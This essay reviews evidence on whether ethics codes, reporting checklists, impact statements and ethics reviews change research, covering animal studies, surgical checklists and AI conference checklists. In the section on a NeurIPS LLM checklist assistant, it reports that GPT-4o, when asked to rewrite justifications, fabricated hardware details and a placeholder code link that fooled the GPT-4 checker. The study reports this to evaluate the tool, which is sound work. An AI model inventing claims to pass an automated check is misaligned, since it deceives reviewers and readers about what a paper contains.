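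No replication of the ACM experiment with software developers seems to have appeared since 2018. Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless cite it in support of the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions, which is a stronger claim than the evidence justifies. Reading the code once probably has no dramatic effect on what developers say they would do, but it could have a modest effect, and years of training and enforcement could have a larger one.

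### Reporting checklists in animal research

A checklist requires a bit more of people than a code, because they have to answer it. The IICARus trial, reported in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), tested a checklist on real papers. It concerned the ARRIVE guidelines, which list what a paper on animal experiments should report, from the animals' housing to how the researchers chose the number of animals. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but endorsement had not led to much better papers.

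Between March and June 2015, the journal *PLOS ONE* randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research into two groups. It handled one group as usual. For the other, authors received an email telling them to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page on which the manuscript dealt with each item. The authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the trial. The journal accepted 340 papers from the control group and 332 from the checklist group (672 in total, although the trial paper's abstract gives 762). Trained assessors scored each paper on 38 items without knowing its group.

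No paper in either group complied with all 38 items. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group. The only item that improved significantly was the description of how the animals were kept, including their food, water and lighting. Without the checklist, 52.1% of papers reported this properly, compared with 74.1% with it. This is presumably among the easiest items to add on the day of submission, because laboratories already know how they keep their animals.

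Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could proceed by entering plausible page numbers. The journal had called the checklist compulsory, but it returned a manuscript without one only once, then let it proceed even if the checklist was still missing. Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 31 never had one. The trial shows that asking authors to fill in a form achieves very little, but it did not test what would happen if somebody checked the form. NeurIPS is stricter about missing checklists, but whether it gets better results depends on how carefully its reviewers compare the answers with the paper.

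Answers that nobody checks can be wrong. Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, examined 250 animal studies published in 2018 by researchers at Danish universities and their co-authors. Eighteen claimed to comply with the ARRIVE guidelines, but none came close to complying. Only three included a checklist, and the reviewers found inconsistencies between the checklists and the papers.

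IICARus may have missed smaller gains because full compliance with 38 items was a very demanding target and the correction for so many comparisons was strict. In an exploratory analysis, 41.5% of papers in the checklist group stated whether the researchers had assigned animals to treatments at random, compared with 29.1% in the control group. The share with a sample size calculation was 7.6% in the checklist group and 3.5% in the control group. But the share reporting blinding, meaning that whoever measures the outcome does not know which animals had the treatment, was 19% in both groups. The request also increased the median time that manuscripts spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

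### A checklist that editors enforced

The *Nature* journals had more success. From May 2013 they required authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist while revising their papers, and editors were closely involved. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares papers from before and after the change, along with papers on similar topics in other journals. The main measure was whether a paper on animals addressed random assignment, blinding, sample size and the exclusion of animals from the analysis. The share that addressed all four rose from 0 of 203 papers to 31 of 189 (16.4%) at the *Nature* journals and stayed at about 0.5% in the other journals.

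A paper could meet most of these requirements by saying that the researchers had *not* taken the precaution. After the change, 115 of 184 papers met the requirement on blinding. Of these, 42 reported blinding and 73 only discussed it, typically to say that nobody had done it. Such a statement lets readers discount the result, but it doesn't make the experiment more reliable. The share of papers reporting blinding also rose, from 4.0% to 22.8%, but the comparison can't show whether more researchers worked blind or more of those who already did so mentioned it.

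This was also not a randomised trial. As *Two Years Later* notes, the journals removed the space limits on methods sections at the same time, which makes it easier to report details with or without a checklist. But the other journals hardly changed, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement.

On the same four topics, only 0.9% of the papers in the *PLOS ONE* checklist group reported everything. The most obvious explanation for the *Nature* checklist's better result is enforcement. *PLOS ONE* sent an email, while the *Nature* journals made the checklist part of how editors handled a paper. The timing may also have helped, because an author revising a paper for *Nature* is close to publication and has a strong reason to do what the editor asks, whereas an author who has just submitted to *PLOS ONE* doesn't yet know whether the effort is worthwhile. The *Nature* checklist also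 focused on fewer points. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them separately.

Other evidence also favours enforcement. Of the Danish papers from 2018, 96.8% stated that the researchers had complied with the law on animal experiments, which Kousholt and colleagues attribute to journals insisting on such a statement. By contrast, the *Journal of Neurophysiology* updated its instructions to authors after an audit exposed poor statistical reporting, but *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness*, which covers 580 papers from 2019 and 2020, reports that several practices had not improved or had worsened.

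Even when a checklist is well enforced, researchers tend to do little beyond what it asks. The *Nature* checklist asks authors to report the sex of their animals or human subjects, because the sexes can respond differently to a disease or drug. *The male default prevails in biomedical research* (Swift-Gallant, Galea and Cahill, 2026) examined 513 papers that *Nature* published in 2025 and found that 82.1% reported sex, but only 7.4% analysed whether it made a difference. An earlier study of neuroscience and psychiatry journals found that about 5% of papers did this analysis in 2019. Some authors wrote that they had not compared males and females because they did not expect any differences.

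Not every study needs such an analysis, and Swift-Gallant and colleagues had no figures for *Nature* from before the checklist. Still, more than a decade after the journal introduced the checklist, reporting is common but the change in research it was meant to encourage is rare. A checklist item on whether a paper discusses misuse could easily have a similar outcome, with discussion of misuse common and changes to the research rare.

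### What surgical checklists can and cannot teach

Supporters of checklists often point to surgery, where researchers have measured deaths rather than what papers report. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Surgical teams go through the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm, for instance, who the patient is, whether the patient has had antibiotics, and that no sponge is missing.

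The study covered 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The researchers also tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the operation, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. However, the study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the same year could account for some of the gain.

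Results like these led hospitals around the world to adopt the checklist, and the Canadian province of Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before they introduced the checklist with a similar number afterwards. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues had reported.

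A Norwegian trial led by Arvid Haugen used a stronger design called a stepped wedge, in which every department eventually adopts the checklist but in a random order. It covered 4,475 operations in five surgical specialties at two hospitals. According to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, total complications, infections and bleeding all fell significantly. But the researchers left out the 25.6% of operations in the checklist phase where teams had not followed the checklist. That weakens the result, because teams may skip a checklist when an operation is rushed or going badly. The groups also differed in their mix of specialties and emergencies.

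The results differ partly because the hospitals introduced the checklist in different ways. In the eight-hospital study, a local investigator at each site led the project, learned where the hospital was falling short, and trained the staff. Urbach and colleagues observe that only studies with team training or a more comprehensive safety system had matched those results. But a lack of training can't fully explain the difference, because 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals said they had used an educational programme or another special measure.

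Another possibility is that many teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without carrying out the steps. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In the eight-hospital study, where people measured whether the steps were done, more than 40% of patients still did not get all six safety measures after the checklist was introduced. Ontario also had less to gain, since its death rate before the checklist was lower than the rate in the eight hospitals afterwards.

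Large programmes sometimes succeed. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, while patients who did not have surgery saw no comparable improvement. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety strategy, so it is hard to say how much the checklist itself contributed.

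On balance, surgical checklists probably save some lives when teams really use them. Much of what makes this possible is missing from an ethics checklist at an AI conference:

| | Surgical checklist | AI ethics checklist |
|---|---|---|
| What an item asks for | A specific action that is known to help, such as giving antibiotics | Often a discussion or a description |
| When people use it | Before and during the operation | When the research is finished |
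| Who hears the answers | Colleagues in the same room | Reviewers, weeks later |
| Who would cause the harm | Mostly the team itself, by mistake | Usually a stranger, on purpose |
| When the harm appears | Mostly within 30 days, in hospital records | Perhaps years later, with no complete record |

The most important difference between surgical checklists and AI conference checklists is who causes the harm. Counting sponges in surgery is meant to catch an accident, whereas someone who wants to make sexual deepfakes will deliberately look for a way around a safety filter. A conference can copy the timing of the surgical checklist and the habit of answering aloud to colleagues, but not the list of proven precautions, because nobody has established such a list for most kinds of AI misuse.

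### An AI assistant for the NeurIPS checklist

If the problem is that nobody checks the answers, a language model could perhaps do it cheaply. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this at NeurIPS 2024. Authors could upload a draft with its completed checklist before the deadline. GPT-4, an OpenAI model since replaced by much stronger ones, compared each answer with the paper and suggested improvements. Only the submitting authors saw the results.

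The assistant received 234 submissions, and the researchers got 78 responses to a follow-up survey from 63 people. Over 70% said the assistant was useful, and a similar share intended to change their paper or checklist. Respondents had been significantly more optimistic about its usefulness before they used it. They had volunteered after the experiment was advertised on a blog, and most submissions led to no survey response. There was also no control group, so nobody knows what the authors would have changed anyway in the last week before a deadline.

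The changes respondents described were mostly to the checklist. Fourteen planned to write fuller justifications, while six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing resources to the paper. Authors submitted the same paper twice in 40 cases, and in 39 of these they rewrote at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. Three authors changed their answer on social impact from "not applicable" to "yes", which could mean that they added a discussion of harm or only that they reconsidered which answer applied.

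The assistant also marked at least eight of the 15 answers as needing improvement for every author, and 12 or more for over half of them. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness. When the researchers ran the same paper through the assistant several times, the scores generally varied less than they did between different papers. The only exception was the question on whether the research conformed to the NeurIPS code of ethics, where a paper's score seems to have depended as much on chance as on the paper.

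Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could fool the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions in up to three rounds, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o fabricated some of the new justifications, describing hardware that did not appear in the paper and inventing a placeholder web address for the code. The assistant accepted them even though it had the text of the paper. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that such an assistant may help authors but would be a poor substitute for human review.

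A current model would probably catch more of these fabrications, but dishonest authors can use current models too. An automatic checker is safest as private advice, because authors have no reason to deceive a tool whose results only they see. Once a good score helps get a paper accepted, authors have an incentive to write for the checker. A human reviewer who opens the link to the code would at least notice that nothing is there.

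### An ethics method in student projects

Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied what happens when people have to consider ethics while designing a product. Five teams of four or five undergraduates at a Finnish university spent ten weeks on a concept and prototype for a futuristic product. Their teachers required them to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for working through a moral problem and justifying the decision. The researchers interviewed each team afterwards but had no control group.

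The students did not like the method, and none of the teams wanted to keep using it. One team called it a burden that they remembered only after they had designed something, and another said it felt forced. Several found ordinary conversations about ethics more useful, and then fitted the results into the nine steps to meet the course requirement. The method did leave a record of which decisions a team had made and why.

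After discussing how someone could misuse the product, one team also changed its design so that the product would register its owner biometrically and nobody else could use it. A submission checklist comes too late to prompt this kind of change, although adding a safeguard to an imaginary product is much easier than adding one to a real one. Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that the mere presence of an ethics tool makes developers more responsible, even when they use it unwillingly. But no teams did the same project without RESOLVEDD, so the difference could have come from the method, the teachers' interest or the conversations.

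The method did not settle who would be accountable for any harm. Some teams argued that they were not accountable because they had only built a prototype. Others had documented their ethical reasoning step by step but still passed accountability on to the end user, who might misuse the product.

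## What authors write in impact statements and checklists

Conferences have collected thousands of impact statements and completed checklists, and several research teams have used content analysis to count what authors wrote in them. This can show which harms authors mention, how much space they give each one and whom they expect to prevent them. It is weaker evidence of what authors thought, because an author may copy a paragraph from an earlier paper, or worry about misuse for weeks and then write only one sentence because of the page limit.

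Impact statements are weak evidence of what authors did. A team that drops a dangerous project usually publishes no paper about it, so an analysis of published statements would miss the cases where writing one helped most. A team may also hold back a model without mentioning it. But the statements are good evidence of what authors report and how they allocate responsibility when they publish.

### The NeurIPS 2020 statements

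*AI Ethics Statements* covers the statements in all 1,898 papers from NeurIPS 2020. The mean length was 169 words and the median 138. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, and the shortest was "Not applicable".

About 10% of the papers (185) opted out in this way or a similar one. The analysts treated every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They found 74 of these ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opting out. Classifying the ambiguous cases differently could put the share anywhere from 7% to 11%. The share was about 25% in theory and optimisation, but only 2% in applications. This is roughly what one would expect, since NeurIPS had excused very theoretical work, though three quarters of the theory papers included a statement anyway.

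The analysts compared good and bad effects by counting synonyms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call this a crude proxy because an author can describe a benefit, such as a method's possible use in hospitals, without using any of the counted words. The counts suggest that the statements emphasised benefits over harms, but they can't show whether authors concealed harms or worked on things that were mostly beneficial.

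Misuse does not seem to have been a leading topic. The word "privacy" occurs 403 times in the statements and "malicious" 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements contain "malicious". The share that discussed misuse was probably higher, because authors can describe it in other words.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the statements in random order and sorted the passages into themes. One of the three did most of the sorting and discussed it with the others, so the counts depend a good deal on that person's judgment.

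| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media, mainly misinformation and deepfakes | 6% |

The most common theme was efficiency, a technical quality that authors often presented as a benefit without saying who would gain. A few pointed out that a more efficient method also makes surveillance cheaper. In another 17 statements, authors praised their work for making a technology available to more people. In one of these, they added that easier image generation would also make harmful deepfakes easier to produce, as later happened with the model variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted.

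Nanayakkara and colleagues found that malicious actors were a recurring theme but did not count how often they came up. Some authors mentioned misuse only in a closing caveat, such as "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". Others argued that their method only improved on existing ones and so gave nobody a new ability. That can be true of each paper in a series even if the papers together turn a clumsy technique into a convincing one.

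Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors indicated who should act to prevent harm in 72 of the 300 statements (24%), and recommended a precaution without saying who should take it in another 22. Those named included practitioners, companies, policymakers, other researchers and sometimes the authors themselves. The study doesn't give separate figures for these groups, so the 24% doesn't show how often authors shifted responsibility to others.

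The 2020 statements are also a poor test of whether writing about harm changes a project. Most authors apparently wrote them near the end of their projects, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the research was well advanced.

### Whom authors held responsible in 2021

In 2021, NeurIPS encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts but no longer required an impact statement. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found statements in 768 of the accepted papers, or 33%, by searching for phrases such as "societal impact". The year before, about 90% of papers had made a real attempt at a statement.

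The search may have missed discussions that used other words. The researchers read twelve of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of societal impact, but a sample this small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 22%. Even then, nearly half of all papers would have discussed their impact, still far below 90%. Many authors in 2020 evidently wrote a statement because they had to. The page limit probably contributed to the fall too, since the discussion now took space away from the science.

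Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements, noting whether authors thought they could do anything about a harm and whom they expected to deal with it. Authors attributed possible harm to malicious users in 33 statements (14%) and to uses outside the intended setting in 41 (18%). In a paper on video compression, for example, the authors warned that people could use the approach "for a variety of purposes beyond our control". In 18 statements, authors wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact.

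When authors assigned the job of identifying or reducing harm to somebody else, it was usually to one of three parties:

- **Practitioners**, meaning the people who apply the method. Authors told them to use "caution" or "care", usually with little further guidance.
- **The subfield.** Authors of a paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, wrote that clustering in general has problems with fairness and privacy, but that their own work would add nothing new.
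- **Future work.** Authors wrote that somebody should study the problem before anyone uses the method in the real world.

Impact statements and checklists contain the most direct textual evidence of responsibility shifting in AI research. Some transfers to practitioners are legitimate. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic method knows more about its patients than the inventor does, so it makes sense to ask the hospital to check for errors. Assigning a duty to the subfield or to future work is harder to defend, because no particular person receives it or can be held to account if nothing is done.

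However, Liu and colleagues don't count these three kinds of transfer, so they may be common or occur in only a few statements. The statements also don't show that authors did less because they had written that others should act. Liu and colleagues suspect that describing harms as outside one's control may strengthen the belief that one isn't responsible for them. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the later behaviour of authors who had to write a statement with that of authors who did not.

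Liu and colleagues found that authors proposed a way to reduce harm in 26 of the 231 statements (11%) and said they had carried one out in 5 (2.2%). If the sample is representative, about 17 of the 2,334 accepted papers reported a safeguard that was already in place. One of the five safeguards addressed the energy used to train large models, and it was a faster algorithm that the paper was proposing anyway. So at most four of the 33 statements that mention malicious users (12%) can have reported a safeguard in place against them. The earlier worked example assumed that authors change a fifth of the projects whose risk they recognise. The 2021 statements suggest this was optimistic, although authors may have taken precautions that they did not describe.

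The same study includes 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. Reviewers also mostly asked for more text, recommending additions in 67% of reviews and removals in 6%. About half of the reviews asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and 27% asked for steps towards reducing harm, which sometimes meant a longer discussion. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were open to at least some of the suggestions every time. One team promised to replace an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn, which would change the research itself. But the conference verified such promises only when it had made acceptance conditional on them, which was rare. The sample leaves out 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews are not public, and these may have included the most serious cases.

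Some ethics reviewers accepted the argument that a problem belonged to the whole subfield. One wrote that the use of two contested image datasets "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". Another thought that possible misuse of an image generator was no reason to reject the paper, because the concern was not unique to that technique. It would be unfair to punish one team for what everyone does, but if reviewers excuse every paper on this ground, nobody deals with the problem. Programme chairs, unlike individual authors or reviewers, could set a rule for all papers of a certain kind.

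### "Yes" answers and acceptance

Checklist answers are easier to tally than impact statements because most of them are ticks. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous checklists from four natural language processing (NLP) conferences in 2020 and 2021. The checklist covered reproducibility, not ethics. Authors had to state whether their paper included items such as a link to the code or the program's running time, but they did not have to include them.

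The more items authors answered with "yes", the more likely the conference was to accept the paper. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped papers by their number of "yes" answers, that number accounted for 53% of the variation in acceptance rates between the groups. It would account for less of the variation between individual papers, because averaging over groups removes most of the differences between them. On a typical question, the acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points above average for papers with a "yes" and 0.7 points below average for papers with a "no".

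The correlation does not show that the checklist improved any paper, because every author had to complete it and there is no comparison group. Careful teams with plenty of time and computing power probably report more details and also do research that reviewers like, and would do both without a checklist. The kind of paper also matters. For a study in linguistic theory, "not applicable" may be the correct answer to most questions, and reviewers may reject the study for other reasons.

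The 664 submissions whose authors ticked "yes" on everything had an acceptance rate 3 to 10 percentage points below the average, depending on the conference. This is evidence that reviewers, who could see the answers, did not simply reward a "yes". Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors clicked through the form as fast as possible, and that reviewers judged the paper instead of the ticks. In total, 848 submissions (8.2%) had the same answer throughout, including 94 with only "not applicable", 89 left entirely blank and one with only "no".

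Looking for identical answers to every item detects only the crudest surface compliance. An author who ticks "yes" on fifteen items and "no" on one looks diligent even if half the answers are false. In the data, 45.9% of submissions claimed to link to their code, but Magnusson and colleagues applied the error rate that reviewers had found at NeurIPS in 2019 and estimated that the true share may be closer to 33%. *ConfReady* (2025), which describes a tool for filling in such checklists, also warns that authors' own answers don't always match the paper.

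Some signs suggest that reporting improved. Researchers had examined 50 papers from a 2018 conference by hand before the checklist existed, and authors reported eight of ten comparable items more often in the later checklists. However, the comparison favours the newer papers, because it relies on authors' own claims about them but on readers' findings for the older ones. The answers hardly changed over the year that the four conferences spanned, so any improvement seems to have come early and then stopped.

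Conferences also accepted some papers whose authors answered "no" to checklist questions. According to the authors' answers, about one in eleven of the papers that collected new data neither described how the data was collected nor made it available. The conferences accepted 28.9% of these, against 39.4% of all papers. That is consistent with the promise not to penalise honest answers, but it also means that reviewers often accepted a serious gap after the authors had pointed it out.

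### The EMNLP 2025 checklists

Magnusson and colleagues could not compare answers with papers because the checklists were anonymous. They recommended publishing the checklists. The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) published those for its 2025 papers, and Jinnath and Zhao (2026) used them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* to study the newer checklist, which also covers ethics and risks. They collected 1,809 checklists from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a second tier of accepted papers. Each checklist has 23 questions, giving 73,922 answers in total.

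A language model converted the forms into data. The researchers checked 71 checklists by hand and found three errors in 2,911 items, so the raw data are probably reliable, though their interpretation is more doubtful.

#### Do authors explain a "no"?

Authors who answer "no" have to give a reason or supply the missing information. Jinnath and Zhao examined 2,074 main-track cases that required such a justification. They classed 213 as empty and 721 as brief (up to ten words). They counted both groups, together 44.9%, as failures and described them as "poor or bad-faith" justifications.

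Word count is a weak measure of quality. In an appendix, Jinnath and Zhao give an example of a suitable explanation for not discussing a licence: "The artifacts are used with their original license." At eight words, it would fail by their own measure. They concede that a ten-word answer can be perfectly adequate. A long answer can also be evasive and still pass.

Some brief answers may be mistakes. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for a paper on how people mention parts of the body, Wu, Wahle and Mohammad (2025) ticked "no" when asked whether they had discussed the intended use of their data. They most likely ticked the wrong box, because their justification cited a section of the paper, as authors are supposed to do after a "yes". An analysis based on word counts would treat this answer as a poorly justified omission.

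The 213 empty answers are firmer evidence, since leaving the field blank is a failure however it is interpreted. About 10% of the required justifications were missing. Blanks were more common on the question about risks (17.1%) than on the one about the use of AI assistants (3.1%), so authors were apparently more willing to explain why they had not described their use of AI assistants than why they had not discussed risks. But the 17.1% represents only about 38 of the 223 papers with a "no" answer on risks.

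The question is whether the paper *discusses* any potential risks, so an author can answer "no" and still believe that there are some. Jinnath and Zhao misread it when they describe those who answer "no" as authors who "claim their work carries no risks".

#### What the 53% counts

The most striking claim in the study is that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. Yet the text reports just 223 "no" answers to the risk question in the main track, or 12% of the 1,809 checklists. The most likely explanation is that the 53% includes everyone who did not answer "yes", and so also those who chose "N/A" (not applicable). On that reading, the answers divide up roughly as follows:

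| Answer to "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" | Checklists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | about 850 | 47% |
| No | 223 | 12% |
| N/A, perhaps including unanswered questions | about 736 | 41% |

Answering "N/A" to a question about risks can be reasonable rather than dismissive, for example when a paper proves a result about grammars. In its guidance, ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, but encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to an application.

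The answers behind such a figure can differ considerably. Cho, Jang and colleagues (2025) answered "no" to the risk question in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for a paper on evaluating chest X-ray reports, and gave a reason. Sharma, Goyal and colleagues (2025) chose "N/A" without explanation in the checklist for a paper on a symbolic language for inclusive communication. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) also chose "N/A", for a paper on classifying names in text, but explained why. Counting every answer except "yes" as dismissing the risks would put all three in the same group.

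Still, 41% is a high share of papers without relevant risks for a conference on empirical methods. The guidance defines risk broadly to include unfairness, privacy and the environmental impact of training large models, and few experiments with language models avoid all of these. "N/A" is also the easiest answer, because it is the only one that requires neither a section of the paper nor a reason. So 12% probably underestimates the share of authors who passed over the question, and 53% overestimates the share who dismissed a real risk.

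Jinnath and Zhao noticed that some authors who answered "yes" to having discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses. Attri and Attri (2026) gave a better, more specific answer in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for a paper on summarising opinions, where they pointed to a paragraph about potential misuse. Nobody has counted how many of the roughly 850 "yes" answers lead to a passage like that.

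The study also treats "N/A" as non-compliance on the questions about human annotators and participants, such as how much the researchers paid them. It finds the lowest compliance on these questions, but papers that involved no such people have nothing to report. Leaving those papers out would give a fairer figure.

#### Contradictory answers

The checklist groups most questions under a parent question. Authors who answer "no" to whether they used or created any data, code or models contradict themselves if they then answer "yes" to whether they documented them. Jinnath and Zhao found at least one such contradiction in 281 main-track checklists (15.5%) and in 18.1% of Findings checklists. The paper's abstract gives 6%, which does not match the counts in the body.

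This is a better measure than word count because it requires no judgement about quality, but it may overcount contradictions. The published forms have a separate symbol for unanswered questions, while the study sorts all answers into "yes", "no" and "N/A". If it recorded some blank parent questions as "no", a few of the contradictions are really omissions. Either way, about one author team in six submitted a form with an error they could have fixed after a quick second look, and reviewers did not get it corrected before publication.

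Contradictions are evidence of carelessness, not of dishonesty or danger, since a team can tick the wrong parent box and still have handled its data well. But contradictions do make it harder to believe that authors used the form to reflect seriously.

Jinnath and Zhao also object that authors repeatedly cite the same few sections. On average, authors cited each section 2.4 times, and more than four times in 132 main-track checklists. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since ACL Rolling Review explicitly allows several questions to point to the same section, and a well-organised paper may describe all its data in one place.

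### The proposed fixes and the value of publication

Jinnath and Zhao propose that the form disable the subordinate questions when authors answer "no" to the parent question, and that it reject empty justifications. They also want a minimum word count, and want reviewers to look more closely at papers that don't discuss risks.

The first fix would easily remove the contradictions, but it would also remove a useful sign of careless answering. The ban on empty fields is reasonable, but a minimum word count would mainly produce longer justifications, as the NeurIPS checklist assistant did. If only a "no" has to meet the minimum, some authors will also switch to "N/A". Requiring a short reason for "N/A" on the risk question would be better, because it would at least separate authors to whom the question may not apply, such as grammar theorists, from those who answered in a hurry.

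Closer scrutiny is the most promising of the proposals because somebody has to read the answer and compare it with the paper. The animal research checklists also worked better where editors enforced them. However, closer scrutiny adds the most work for reviewers, who are unpaid and already have the paper itself to judge.

The study's findings on the checklist are harsh, but the study was possible only because the organisers had made the forms public. ACL Rolling Review explained in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that publication would let other researchers see how authors had dealt with ethical questions, and might encourage authors to think more carefully. Conferences that keep their forms private may have just as many blanks and contradictions, but outsiders cannot find them.

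It is not yet known whether authors are more careful when their answers are made public. Jinnath and Zhao believe the EMNLP authors knew their answers would become public, but the announcement came in June 2025 and was addressed to authors about to commit a paper to the conference, which happens after review. Some may have filled in the form before they heard about this. Later conferences should give a cleaner comparison, because their authors have had plenty of notice.

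Publication also lets readers check the "yes" answers. Jinnath and Zhao matched about 91% of the references to the text of the cited sections, but did not have time to examine whether those sections contain what the authors claimed. Someone who read a few hundred of the sections cited for the risk question could count how many describe a specific misuse, how many mention a safeguard, and how many leave the problem to practitioners or future work.

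## Whether ethics review changes the research

Of the tools that conferences use, ethics review has the best chance of getting researchers to change a project. Unlike a checklist, which authors fill in themselves, it has other people judge the work while the authors still need the conference's approval. It is also easier to study over time, because some conferences publish their reviews.

### From a flag to a decision

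The process starts when an ordinary reviewer, or the area chair who supervises a paper's reviewers, ticks a box on the review form. At NeurIPS in 2021 they flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, according to Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. The rest of the procedure went as follows:

1. The organisers assigned each flagged paper to two ethics reviewers, drawn from a pool of 105 people with expertise in areas such as privacy, law and fairness.
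2. The ethics reviewers wrote comments, which the authors and the ordinary reviewers could read and answer.
3. In most cases the ordinary reviewers and area chair then took the advice into account and made their recommendation. The few serious cases went to the ethics review chairs and the programme chairs.
4. The chairs accepted the paper, accepted it on condition that the authors make certain changes, or rejected it.

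Under the current NeurIPS rules, too, ethics reviewers only advise.

In 2023, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, added a filter in which the programme chairs went through all 190 flagged papers and sent ethics reviewers only those that needed ethical expertise. At least 20 received a detailed review. To save effort, ICLR gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. NeurIPS in 2021 had sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even those with no chance of acceptance, so that all authors could learn from the comments.

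The 2021 conference of the North American chapter of the ACL (NAACL) also had a separate ethics committee, and *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports its results.

| Conference | Papers flagged | Accepted on ethical conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 (main track) | 265 | 8, all later accepted | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | about 150 | 7, of which 6 later accepted | 1 (the seventh) |
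| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 | None reported |

Together, the three conferences made publication depend on an ethical problem for 21 of about 605 flagged papers (3.5%). One of the 21 was a NeurIPS paper, and NeurIPS rejected it because the chairs thought the authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due.

The organisers intended these numbers to be low. Bengio and colleagues describe ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive", and NeurIPS (2026) still tells prospective ethics reviewers that the process is neither disciplinary nor punitive. When the conference has rejected papers for gross violations, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. A small number of rejections therefore does not mean the process has failed, because its success depends on whether authors do something differently afterwards.

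The conferences' own reports contain little evidence on whether ethics review changes the research. In 2021, NeurIPS authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%). Bengio and colleagues say that some made significant improvements but don't say how many. Many ethics reviewers asked only for more discussion, though others wanted a different dataset, more experiments or limits on distribution. Even the conditions for acceptance could be about reporting. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, most conditions included a request to clarify how the authors had handled research on human subjects.

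Under the somewhat stricter 2026 instructions, NeurIPS reviewers should request an ethics review only for a concern that would justify rejection if it proved correct. The handbook lists a paper's failure to discuss the dual-use implications of its method as a clear problem that needs no ethics expert. The area chair can then have the authors revise the paper, or reject it and encourage them to submit it elsewhere. In either case, the authors can fix the problem by adding the missing discussion.

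### How reliable the flags are

In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the reviewers were evidently reacting to something in the papers, but whether a risky paper was flagged still depended heavily on who read it.

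The ethics reviewers often disagreed as well. Judging from the percentages Bengio and colleagues published, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39% of papers with two ethics reviews, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers simply because the results were poorly presented.

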